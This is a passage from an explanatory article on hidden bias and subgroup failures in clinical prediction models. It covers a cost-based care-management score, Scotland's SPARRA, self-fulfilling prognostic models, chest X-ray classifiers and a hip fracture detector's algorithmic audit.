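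|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform similarly on the usual measures, and a developer could have defended any of them. But the share of Black patients almost doubles from the first model to the last. Even the last model's share is well below the simulation's 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

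The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients in its own data and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to an index combining health and cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. This was a first experiment, and in 2019 the new target was still only planned for a future version of the product.

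According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the study's funder, the researchers then offered other organisations free help with removing bias from their models. To catch such proxies earlier, *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends that developers draw a diagram of causes and effects before training a model. The diagram can show that access to care affects cost but is missing from the data, provided someone knows that access matters.

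### When cost is the right target

The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was defensible, and Obermeyer and colleagues call it reasonable. Care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs may offer the largest savings. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. For an insurer setting next year's budget, cost is the quantity to predict rather than a proxy for it, and a model that predicted illness instead would give the wrong budget.

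The defence of predicting total costs is weaker when the score is used to choose patients. The programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system that aimed only to save money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs. The table also suggests that it would lose little by predicting illness instead, since the illness model captured 18.2% of avoidable costs and the total-cost model 18.7%.

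A deeper objection to predicting cost also applies to predicting illness. The programme should go to the patients who would benefit most, and they may not be the sickest. Someone with six advanced diseases may gain less from a nurse's calls than someone with three that are just getting out of control. Health systems assume that need and benefit go together, but they can't test that assumption with cost records or diagnoses.

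### Unplanned admissions in Scotland

Public Health Scotland predicts unplanned care, as the admissions company in the NHS review did. Every month it calculates a score called SPARRA for about 80% of the population, which estimates each person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. General practitioners use the score to find people who might benefit from early help.

Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, found that the third version of the score was well calibrated by age, sex, deprivation and place of residence. The result for ethnicity was harder to interpret because 11.5% of the records had no ethnicity data. They argue against adjusting the score to equalise error rates between groups, because the adjusted score would predict admissions less well overall. The same conflict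 arises with other fairness metrics.

That argument holds if the aim is to predict admissions. It leaves open whether people with equal scores are equally ill, just as good calibration on cost did in the American study. Differences in access could distort the answer in either direction:

- People who live far from a hospital may stay at home with an illness that would put a city resident on a ward. Their scores would then understate their need.
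- People who struggle to see a general practitioner may end up in hospital with something that earlier treatment would have controlled. They would have more admissions for the same underlying disease, and higher scores.

The second pattern may be partly useful, because these people might gain a lot from early help. In the American data, Black patients had nearly twice as many emergency visits as White patients but fewer outpatient visits, which hints at the same pattern. Thoma and colleagues did not study how doctors act on SPARRA, and say they therefore cannot identify disadvantaged groups. A natural next step would be to compare patients with equal risk scores using a direct measure of illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

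*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) explains why the reference outcome for the fourth version of the tool included deaths as well as emergency admissions. The data contained 57,183 records of people who died within the year without an emergency admission. Counting them as "not admitted" would have treated death as a good result, and the model might have given low scores to people at risk of sudden death. The team accepted that, with deaths included, the score could no longer distinguish a likely death at home from a likely admission.

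They also excluded people without an existing SPARRA score, many of whom had had no contact with the health service. Leaving aside people who had already died, 3.4% of the excluded records were followed by an admission or death within a year, compared with 8.9% of those included. The published metrics do not cover these excluded people, whose risk was lower but not negligible.

Another difficulty was that doctors were already acting on version 3 of the score. If they give extra care to everyone with a certain risk factor and it prevents admissions, the factor looks harmless in the data used to train version 4. The new score would then rate these patients as low-risk, and doctors might withdraw the care that was protecting them. Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores. This slightly worsens both AUC and calibration, so a developer who chose by metrics alone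 would reject the safeguard.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

A harmful response to a prediction can make the prediction look right, whereas in Scotland a helpful response could make it look wrong. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a harmful response has this effect. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before.

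The paper's main example is a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict survival from the speed of tumour growth, and keeps the treatment for the patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws radiotherapy from the patients who were benefiting from it.

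Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and used to give them all radiotherapy. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. The model learned from the old records, so it predicts 60% survival for the slow-growing group and 40% for the fast-growing group. The hospital now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 50%. Nothing else changes, including the mix of patients.

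| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of survivors whom the model put in the better group | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Share of deaths that the model put in the worse group | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

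The third and fourth rows are the model's sensitivity and specificity for survival. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as the 2023 preprint of the paper shows. Twenty more deaths within six months raised the AUC by widening the difference between the groups.

Checking calibration would have revealed a problem in this example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not affected outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because the change made no difference. The danger is that a hospital might respond to poor calibration by simply retraining the model on the new records. The prediction for fast tumours would then drop to 20%, calibration would be perfect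 again, and the hospital would go on withholding the treatment.

A model's AUC can also fall when the model helps patients. Suppose a model labels 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk, and without a preventive drug, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients have heart attacks. Doctors then start giving the drug to the high-risk group, and its heart attacks fall to 20. The model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60 because the model has helped to prevent 20 of the heart attacks it predicted. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might switch the model off.

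These results come from a deliberately simple setting, with two groups of patients and a hospital that had previously treated either everybody or nobody. Real treatment decisions are more mixed. In that setting, however, the researchers' simulations produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without unusually large treatment effects.

Doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with predicted survival below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may worsen. If ECMO later improves enough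 to save them, nobody will find out, because none of them receive it.

An accurate model can be especially harmful to a group that has long received worse care. It will predict worse outcomes for the group's members, and if doctors reserve a scarce treatment for patients with good prospects, they will withhold it from these patients because of the effects of past poor care. This can happen even when the outcome is death, which is recorded reliably and is not a proxy. Developers therefore have to ask what treatment each group received when the data were collected, as well as whether the outcome means the same thing for each group.

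Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model in use with a trial that randomly gives some doctors or care teams access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors or teams don't have access. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other changes in care can distort the result. A randomised trial of a care-management score could also examine which patients benefit from a place in the programme, if it enrolled enough people from each group.

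## Chest X-ray classifiers and the patients their averages hid

The care-management score failed sick patients because it predicted the wrong outcome. A chest X-ray classifier is a model that scores an image for each disease on a list. It usually predicts what the doctor wants to know, but some classifiers have done far worse for particular patients than their averages suggested. In the best-known case, those were patients with untreated disease. In later studies, the affected patients were mostly young, female, Black or poor, and researchers disagree about how much of that gap comes from the models.

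### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, but the edge of the collapsed lung may be only a faint line.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested a public copy of CheXNet. Stanford researchers had presented the model in 2017 as matching radiologists at detecting pneumonia. The test images came from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The dataset had one label for all collapsed lungs, so the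 radiologist went back through the test set and recorded which ones had a drain.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Share of cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 |

The PPV differed as well, at 90% with a drain and 60% without one.

The likely explanation is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the disease in the data but is not part of it. Training adjusts a model towards whatever in the image predicts the label. If most collapsed lungs come with a drain, a model that detects the drain gets most of the answers right without detecting the collapse. Test images from the same hospital also contain drains, so the model scores well on them too. The gap in AUC shows that the model was much weaker on undrained lungs, but it does not prove that the model relied on drains, because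 lungs that doctors leave undrained may have smaller collapses that are harder for anyone to see.

Patients without a chest drain most need the model to work, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. A drain also means that a doctor has already made the diagnosis, much as an antibiotic order did in the sepsis records, so flagging a drained lung adds little. If a model finds 78 of 80 drained lungs and 10 of 20 undrained ones, its sensitivity is 88%, but it has missed half of the patients whom a flag could have helped. An emergency department that used the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first would mostly be looking for untreated collapsed lungs. The AUC of 0.77 for undrained lungs would therefore be a better guide to its safety there than the published 0.87.

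### When a weak subgroup is a hazard

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this kind of failure hidden stratification. They expected it where a subgroup is rare, its labels are less accurate, its visible signs are subtle, or the other cases come with a misleading clue such as the drain. They also worried that, because serious forms of a disease tend to be less common than mild ones, an average gives most weight to the patients whom an error would harm least.

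A low AUC in a subgroup does not by itself show that those patients are in danger, however. The same researchers trained a model to classify limb X-rays as normal or abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal implants, and 0.76 for images showing worn joints. Poor labels probably contributed to the low figure, because only 60% of the images with worn joints were labelled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those with fractures. The researchers thought this weakness unlikely to matter clinically, since worn joints are seldom a surprise and seldom cause sudden complications. A similar AUC, about 0.77, was alarming for collapsed lungs that had not been drained.

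Splitting the results by age, sex and ethnicity would probably not have exposed the problem with drains, because drains were not in the records. Such splits are still the standard approach in medical imaging, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Automatic searches for weak subgroups, such as the one by Subbaswamy and colleagues, also need a feature or pattern in the data that separates the failures from the successes.

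### The drain in newer models

CheXNet learned from fixed disease labels. Many newer classifiers are vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. A user can then ask about a disease in words, even if the developers supplied no labels for it.

Chest drains still affect how well models detect a collapsed lung. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six vision-language models on two sets of images, one in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and one in which none did. On a prevalence-adjusted metric that summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity, five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on the set with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was little better than chance at classifying X-rays in general, so its result doesn't show that it avoids the problem.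 Radiologists' reports often describe the tubes in the chest along with the disease, which may be how these models came to associate the two.

Sourget and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models classified chest X-rays well after researchers had masked out the lungs. A good AUC is therefore weak evidence that a model bases its classifications on the part of the body where the disease is.

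### Ill patients whom the models called healthy

Hospitals record age and sex, and often ethnicity and insurance. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used these records to study which ill patients a classifier wrongly labels as healthy. They trained models on each of three public datasets and on all three combined.

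| Dataset | Images | Average AUC | Sex most often wrongly cleared | Age most often wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 371,858 | 0.834 | Female | Under 20 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 223,648 | 0.805 | Female | 20 to 40 |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 112,120 | 0.835 | Male | Over 80 |
| All three | 707,626 | 0.859 | Female | Under 20 |

Their measure uses the label "no finding", which applies to an image when none of the listed diseases is marked as present. The models predict this label as they predict each disease, so a false positive for "no finding" is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients who are wrongly called healthy in this way. The researchers chose it with triage in mind, where a patient whom the model calls healthy goes to the back of the queue.

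Only the Boston data included ethnicity and insurance. There, the model wrongly cleared Black and Hispanic patients more often than White patients. It also wrongly cleared more people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, which the researchers used as a rough sign of poverty. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher underdiagnosis rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But under-20s accounted for only 2.2% of the Boston images, so the rates for them are based on few patients.

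The NIH results showed the opposite pattern, with men and patients over 80 faring worst. The researchers estimated the rate for over-80s from only 37 test images. The NIH hospital also admits patients because they have an illness its scientists are studying, so they are a poor guide to patients at an ordinary hospital.

These models mostly raised fewer false alarms in the groups they underdiagnosed, so they leaned towards labelling those patients healthy. A model that was simply less accurate for a group would miss more disease and also raise more false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took the pattern as evidence that the models reproduce, and may amplify, doctors' own tendency to underdiagnose the same groups, but their critics interpret it differently.

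### Labels, disease rates and a single threshold

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that the study cannot separate a biased model from biased data, partly because the groups differ in age and in how much disease they have. In the Stanford data, 9% of the images of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% for those under 40. The study applied a single decision threshold to everyone.

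Prevalence does not directly affect the underdiagnosis rate, which counts only ill patients, but it can affect it indirectly. A model can estimate a patient's approximate age from an X-ray and learn that young patients' chests are usually healthy. It may then give all young patients higher "no finding" scores, so that more of the ill ones cross the threshold and are missed. This would produce the study's pattern of more missed disease and fewer false alarms in the young. Epic's sepsis model may have missed so many young adults for a similar reason.

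In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), Glocker, Jones and colleagues had already tested the idea on similar models. They resampled the test images so that the White, Asian and Black groups were equal in size and alike in age and disease rates, then compared underdiagnosis rates before and after.

| Underdiagnosis rate | White | Asian | Black |
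|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, original test set | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Boston, rebalanced | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Stanford, original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Stanford, rebalanced | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Most of the gap disappeared. The gap had also stayed about the same when the researchers tested each hospital's images with the model trained at the other hospital, which again suggests that it came from the mix of patients in the test sets.

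A second gap remained after rebalancing. The models still missed more cases of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in Black patients than in White patients (28% against 22% at Stanford, and 20% against 15% in Boston). In Boston the AUC was no lower for Black patients, so a lower threshold for effusion might close the gap, though with more false alarms. At Stanford the AUC was slightly lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87), so the model was somewhat worse at ranking those with effusion above those without, and no threshold would fully make up for that.

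Rebalancing helps to explain the first gap, but the patients a hospital treats are not rebalanced. At the threshold the researchers used, the classifier wrongly cleared one in four ill Black patients in Boston and about one in five ill White patients. If the cause is that Black patients in the data were younger, the hazard remains and affects young patients of every ethnicity. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may make no difference to the patient. The cause does affect the remedy, because a hospital can change a threshold in an afternoon but cannot correct wrong labels by doing so.

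Their objection about labels is harder to answer. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. On F1, a metric that combines sensitivity and PPV, it scored only 0.76 against radiologists' own labels for "no finding" in the Stanford data. The radiologists may also have missed disease more often in some groups. If three of ten ill patients in such a group have reports that wrongly say the lungs are clear, a model that repeats the radiologists' mistakes finds seven patients and gets a perfect score, while a model that finds all ten appears to have raised three false alarms. Such labels can make a biased model look fair or a fair one look biased, and the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one. Settling this would require new labels from experts or confirmed diagnoses.

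Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second objection to the study in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. According to Lee's (2022) news report on the exchange, *Diagnosis*, the original team accepted several points in its reply, including the effect of differing disease rates, the difficulty of training on biased data and the weakness of labels extracted by software. The team maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinical use.

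The study does not show that the models learned to discriminate by ethnicity, and much of the "no finding" gap probably came from applying one threshold to groups that differ in age and health. But a hospital installs the model with its threshold, so a safety case has to cover the errors they produce together.

The researchers ran the models on old images, so no patient came to harm in these studies. Lee and colleagues therefore classify the chest X-ray findings as a difference in model performance and a potential safety signal, meaning a pattern that could plausibly contribute to preventable harm and needs investigation.

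### Gaps in vision-language and foundation models

Models that learn from reports avoid fixed disease labels, so they might pick up less of the bias in those labels. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with CheXzero, one of the six models that Sourget's team examined. They used images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Radiologists supplied some of the reference answers directly, which partly meets the objection about labels.

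On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero matched or beat three radiologists overall for three findings, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But for all three findings, its gaps in missed disease between men and women, young and old, and Black and White patients were larger than the radiologists'. The paper reports extremely small p-values for these comparisons, one about 10⁻²⁰⁶. They presumably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 666 images. Resampling adds no patients, so the evidence is much weaker than the p-values suggest.

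The larger datasets give stronger evidence of age gaps. In the Boston data, CheXzero's underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. In Spanish data, the share of missed cases differed by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the over-80s for 45 of 48 findings. The gap was 100 points for one finding, the breathing tube that surgeons insert through the neck. Only 163 images showed the tube, and few of those patients can have been young adults, so that gap is probably weak evidence about the model.

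Sourget and colleagues also found clear gaps by age in their six models and smaller ones by sex and race. Their results for Asian patients and for 18- to 25-year-olds varied widely because few patients in those groups had any given disease. Gaps by age are the most consistent finding across these studies, although public discussion of them has focused on race.

A more accurate model does not reliably have smaller gaps between subgroups. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of adding a classifier to Rad-DINO, a foundation model (a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to particular tasks). They kept the network itself fixed. The most elaborate classifier had the highest AUC for all eight labels tested, and for pneumonia it raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.86. But the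 gaps between subgroups shrank for some diseases and grew for others.

The study compared only AUCs, so it didn't measure the kind of gap in underdiagnosis rates that was at issue in the dispute. In Glocker's results for the Boston data, the AUC for "no finding" was 0.85 for both Black and White patients, but the underdiagnosis rate was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients.

### Race in the image

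One suspected cause of the gaps is that these networks can detect race from an X-ray and might use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. In Yang and colleagues' test, three radiologists identified race little better than chance, but a simple classifier built on CheXzero's internal features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

A model's ability to predict race from X-rays is poor evidence that it uses race to diagnose disease. Glocker and colleagues found that the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs predicted race from X-rays about as well as those of a network trained to detect disease. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the version of Rad-DINO whose features carried the least information about race had some of the largest performance gaps between groups. Measuring how much information about patients a network's features carry is therefore no substitute for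 counting its errors in each group.

### Why the error rates cannot all match

When a disease is more common in one group than another, a model that makes any false alarms cannot have the same sensitivity, PPV and false positive rate in both groups, even if the labels are perfect. A positive here is again a flag for disease, so the false positive rate is the share of healthy people the model flags.

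The reason is simple arithmetic. In a group of N people with prevalence p, pN people are ill, and the model correctly flags sensitivity × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false flags. Dividing that by the number of healthy people, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

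If PPV and sensitivity are the same in two groups, only the first term can differ, and it depends entirely on prevalence. With a PPV of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.8, two groups of 1,000 people look like this:

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 of 900 | 160 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

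A healthy person in the second group is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm, although the model finds the same share of ill people in both groups and its flags are correct equally often. If a developer required a false positive rate of 8.9% in both groups and kept the PPV at 50%, the second group would have 71 false flags and 71 correct ones. Sensitivity there would fall to 36%, and the model would miss 129 ill people instead of 40. Keeping sensitivity at 80% with the same 8.9% false positive rate would raise the PPV to 69%, but that would require a model that better separates ill from healthy people in that group.

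Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues met this conflict in their own results. Ill young people were more likely than ill old people to receive a wrong all-clear, but an all-clear was more likely to be correct for a young person. Both can hold because so many more of the young are healthy. With invented numbers for 1,000 patients of each age:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people wrongly cleared | 50 of 200 (25%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |
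| Healthy people cleared | 600 of 800 | 240 of 400 |
| Share of all-clears that are wrong | 50 of 650 (8%) | 90 of 330 (27%) |

The first row alone would lead a reader to conclude that the model endangers young patients, and the last row alone that it endangers old ones.

### Choosing the metric from the use

Which row matters depends on how the hospital uses the model's output. If an all-clear sends an X-ray to the back of the queue, the hazard is that an ill patient waits too long, and the share of ill patients whom the model clears measures this most directly. Yang and colleagues compared missed disease for this reason. If an all-clear means that no radiologist will ever look at the image, the hospital also needs the last row, which gives the chance that a patient who goes home is ill. If a flag leads straight to an invasive test, false alarms and PPV matter more. If doctors read the score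 as a probability and weigh it against other evidence, it has to be calibrated in each group.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues hold that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where disease rates differ, since an ill person gains nothing from belonging to a healthier group. This is a strong argument for triage. A developer could equalize the rates by giving each group its own threshold, but the researchers list serious drawbacks. False alarm rates may then differ more between groups, and staff must know which group each patient belongs to. Combining the categories of sex, age, ethnicity and insurance in the Boston data would require 180 thresholds, some based on a handful of ill patients. People also describe their own ethnicity inconsistently. Separate thresholds by age look more practical, because hospitals record age reliably and the gaps by age are the largest.

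There is no general rule for how large a gap is tolerable. Lee and colleagues recommend setting the limit in advance, based on how severe the harm could be and which kind of error matters more, with stricter limits for high-risk diagnostic systems. They add that when a subgroup is too small for a stable estimate, the lack of a statistically significant gap should not count as evidence of safety.

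### Equality by making one group worse

A developer can always close a gap by making the better-served group worse off. If a model misses 10 of every 100 ill people in one group and 20 of every 100 in another, randomly discarding one in nine of its correct flags in the first group raises the misses there to 20. This closes the gap, but ten more ill people in every 100 in the first group get a wrong all-clear, and nobody in the second group is safer. Some methods of equalising both missed cases and false alarms do require randomly altering outputs for one group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that this is ethically desirable, especially in medicine, where a disease may be harder to detect in some groups.

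Weak models can look fair for the same reason. *FairLLaVA* (2026) studied models that write X-ray reports. It found that several general-purpose and medical models had small gaps between demographic groups, but their reports were substantially worse than those of the best models. It proposes a score that combines the size of the gap with the quality of the reports. This is better than reporting the gap alone, but a combined score can hide which of the two has changed.

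A gap between groups can also widen while both become safer. If radiologists working alone miss 30 of every 100 cases in each of two groups, and with a model's help they miss 10 in one and 20 in the other, using the model prevents harm in both groups but creates a 10-point gap. That gap is a good reason to improve the model for the second group, but not to withhold it from both.

The choice is harder when improving detection in one group worsens it in another. A department that can read only 50 X-rays urgently each day might lower the threshold for young patients and raise it for old ones, so that it finds more disease in the young and less in the old. Clinicians would have to judge whether this trade-off is worthwhile, given how dangerous a delay is at each age.

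For safety, setting a maximum miss rate that applies to every group is therefore more useful than requiring equal rates. For collapsed lungs, the limit would have to apply to patients without a drain. If the model exceeds the limit for some group, the hospital can leave those patients out of the automated queue and have radiologists read their X-rays as before.

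## A hip fracture detector and the methods for testing subgroups

A hospital that sets a maximum miss rate for every group of patients still has to decide which groups to test, how many patients each test needs, and what to do when the model fails the test for a group. Developers in Adelaide published an unusually frank attempt at this testing, in which they looked for the worst mistakes of their hip fracture detector after it had outperformed radiologists.

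Doctors fail to diagnose up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture from the first X-ray. They send these patients for more imaging, which shows a fracture in about a third of them. Late diagnosis can delay surgery, and delayed surgery is associated with more deaths. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and compares it with five radiologists on 400 emergency X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. No doctor in the study matched the model's sensitivity or specificity.

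The comparison was somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because the researchers counted an answer of "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a negative, although that patient would have had a scan. When the researchers counted such answers as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

The researchers also ran the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford in California.

| | Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.0001 |
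|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures flagged | 191 of 200 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Intact hips left unflagged | 199 of 200 | 41 of 41 | 36 of 41 |
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

The AUC barely changed, but at the original threshold the model missed a quarter of the fractures, which the researchers said would make it clinically unusable there. To restore the sensitivity, they had to cut the threshold to about one six-thousandth of its original value. They knew of no earlier report of such a shift in medical AI. The later breast screening studies in Grampian and London found the same problem, although the scores in those studies moved in the other direction.

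### What the audit found

The team first checked groups that it had defined before testing, by age, sex and type of fracture. These are some of the results:

| Group | Cases | Model's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Moderately displaced fractures | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

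The researchers saw nothing obviously wrong here. But the radiologists did better than the detector only on subtle fractures, which are the ones doctors would most want help with. Nine cases are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

A radiologist then reviewed each of the model's ten errors. One was a missed fracture that a doctor would easily see, because the broken ends had moved well apart. The AUC of 1.000 for these displaced fractures did not reveal the miss. It means that they almost always scored higher than intact hips, but one could still score below 0.62.

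Heatmaps of the image areas that influenced the model suggested a possible cause. The model seemed to rely on Shenton's line, a smooth curve that runs from the inner edge of the thigh bone to the pelvis, and it often ignored the bone's outer edge. The displaced fragments may have happened to form a similar curve. The researchers caution that a single error can't establish this explanation.

The radiologist also noticed that abnormal bones recurred among the model's errors. The team went back through all 400 images and found six hips with either Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal structure of bone, or a badly deformed femoral head. The model was wrong on three of the six, compared with ten of the 400 overall. Two of the three were missed fractures, and the third was the model's only false alarm.

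With six cases, the true error rate could be from about 12% to 88%. The team also defined the group after seeing the errors, which tends to make a group look worse than it is. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings are statistically unreliable and say that the purpose was to discover possible failures. Even 12% would be nearly five times the overall error rate, so the error rate in this group was worth testing properly.

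The audit could not examine ethnicity because the records did not include it. It also excluded hips with metal implants, which made up 27% of the hospital's hip images, so a hospital using the model would need another way to read those images.

### The steps of the medical algorithmic audit

In *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), Liu, Glocker and colleagues set out the general method and use the hip detector as their example. They adapted the method from an audit that other researchers had designed for AI in any industry.

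| Step | What the auditors do | In the hip fracture audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | State what the model is for, how it should improve care, and which outcomes must never happen | Find fractures so that patients reach surgery sooner |
| Mapping | Trace the data into the model and its output through the clinic, then rank what could go wrong | Score each failure for severity and frequency |
| Collecting materials | Gather the model, test data and earlier evaluations | Test images, heatmaps and design documents |
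| Testing | Review errors, test subgroups and try difficult inputs | Find the errors in abnormal bones |
| Reflection | Decide whether to continue, change, restrict or withdraw the model, and plan the next audit | Monitor deformed hips, and exclude them if the failure is confirmed |

The ranking in the second step comes from engineering, where it is called failure modes and effects analysis. The hip auditors scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Some audits add a score for how easily staff would notice the failure. The hip auditors left it out because most of the failures would have been hard to notice.

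Liu and colleagues warn against treating the combined number as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for it. If auditors multiply the two scores, a possible death once in six months gets the same score of 4 as a harmless nuisance several times a day. The number can help auditors decide what to test first, as long as they separately examine anything that could kill a patient.

To test difficult inputs, the auditors alter an image or choose a difficult one and check how the output changes. Liu and colleagues cite a COVID-19 detector that researchers misled with the markers that label the left and right sides of a chest X-ray. Outside auditors rarely get access to a model's code, but they can learn most of what they need by running their own cases through the model.

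The method depends heavily on who carries it out. Two auditors could easily rank the risks differently or see different patterns in the same ten errors. The work requires both clinical and computing skills, which few people have together, and Liu and colleagues do not settle who should do it.

### Choosing subgroups by hazard

Most studies that report subgroups use those already in the table of patient characteristics, such as age and sex. Liu and colleagues recommend adding groups chosen for the clinical task, starting with those in which an error would be most dangerous. For example, steroid creams treat many non-infectious rashes but often make infectious ones worse. A rash model therefore needs a separate test on infectious rashes, even if they are a small share of the cases.

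One hazard with hip fractures is that a patient whose fracture was missed goes home and walks on it. The groups to test would include people with subtle fractures, and perhaps people with dementia, who may be unable to explain that standing hurts. Splitting the results by age and sex would not isolate either group. Lee and colleagues similarly advise choosing features with a plausible link to failure, and warn against using demographic categories as crude substitutes for biology.

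The same reasoning applies to the stages of a procedure. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that outlines instruments in surgical video. The model's performance looked acceptable as a simple average over all frames, but it was substantially worse in the two most important phases of the operation.

Choosing groups this way is slow, because hospital records seldom contain the necessary labels and an expert has to go through the cases by hand. Experts also miss groups. Before the hip model was tested, a radiologist drew up a detailed list of fracture types by location and displacement, but the groups tested in advance did not include abnormal bone, which was identified only in the review of errors.

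### Searching for unknown subgroups

An algorithm can try far more groups than a person can. Subbaswamy and colleagues, who include FDA scientists, call theirs AFISP. They demonstrated it on a model that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate, using records of 60,998 stays at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. It works in five steps:

1. The evaluator supplies the model, the test records, a performance metric and a list of features that might define a subgroup. Here the metric was AUC, and the 91 features included diagnoses, age and route of admission.
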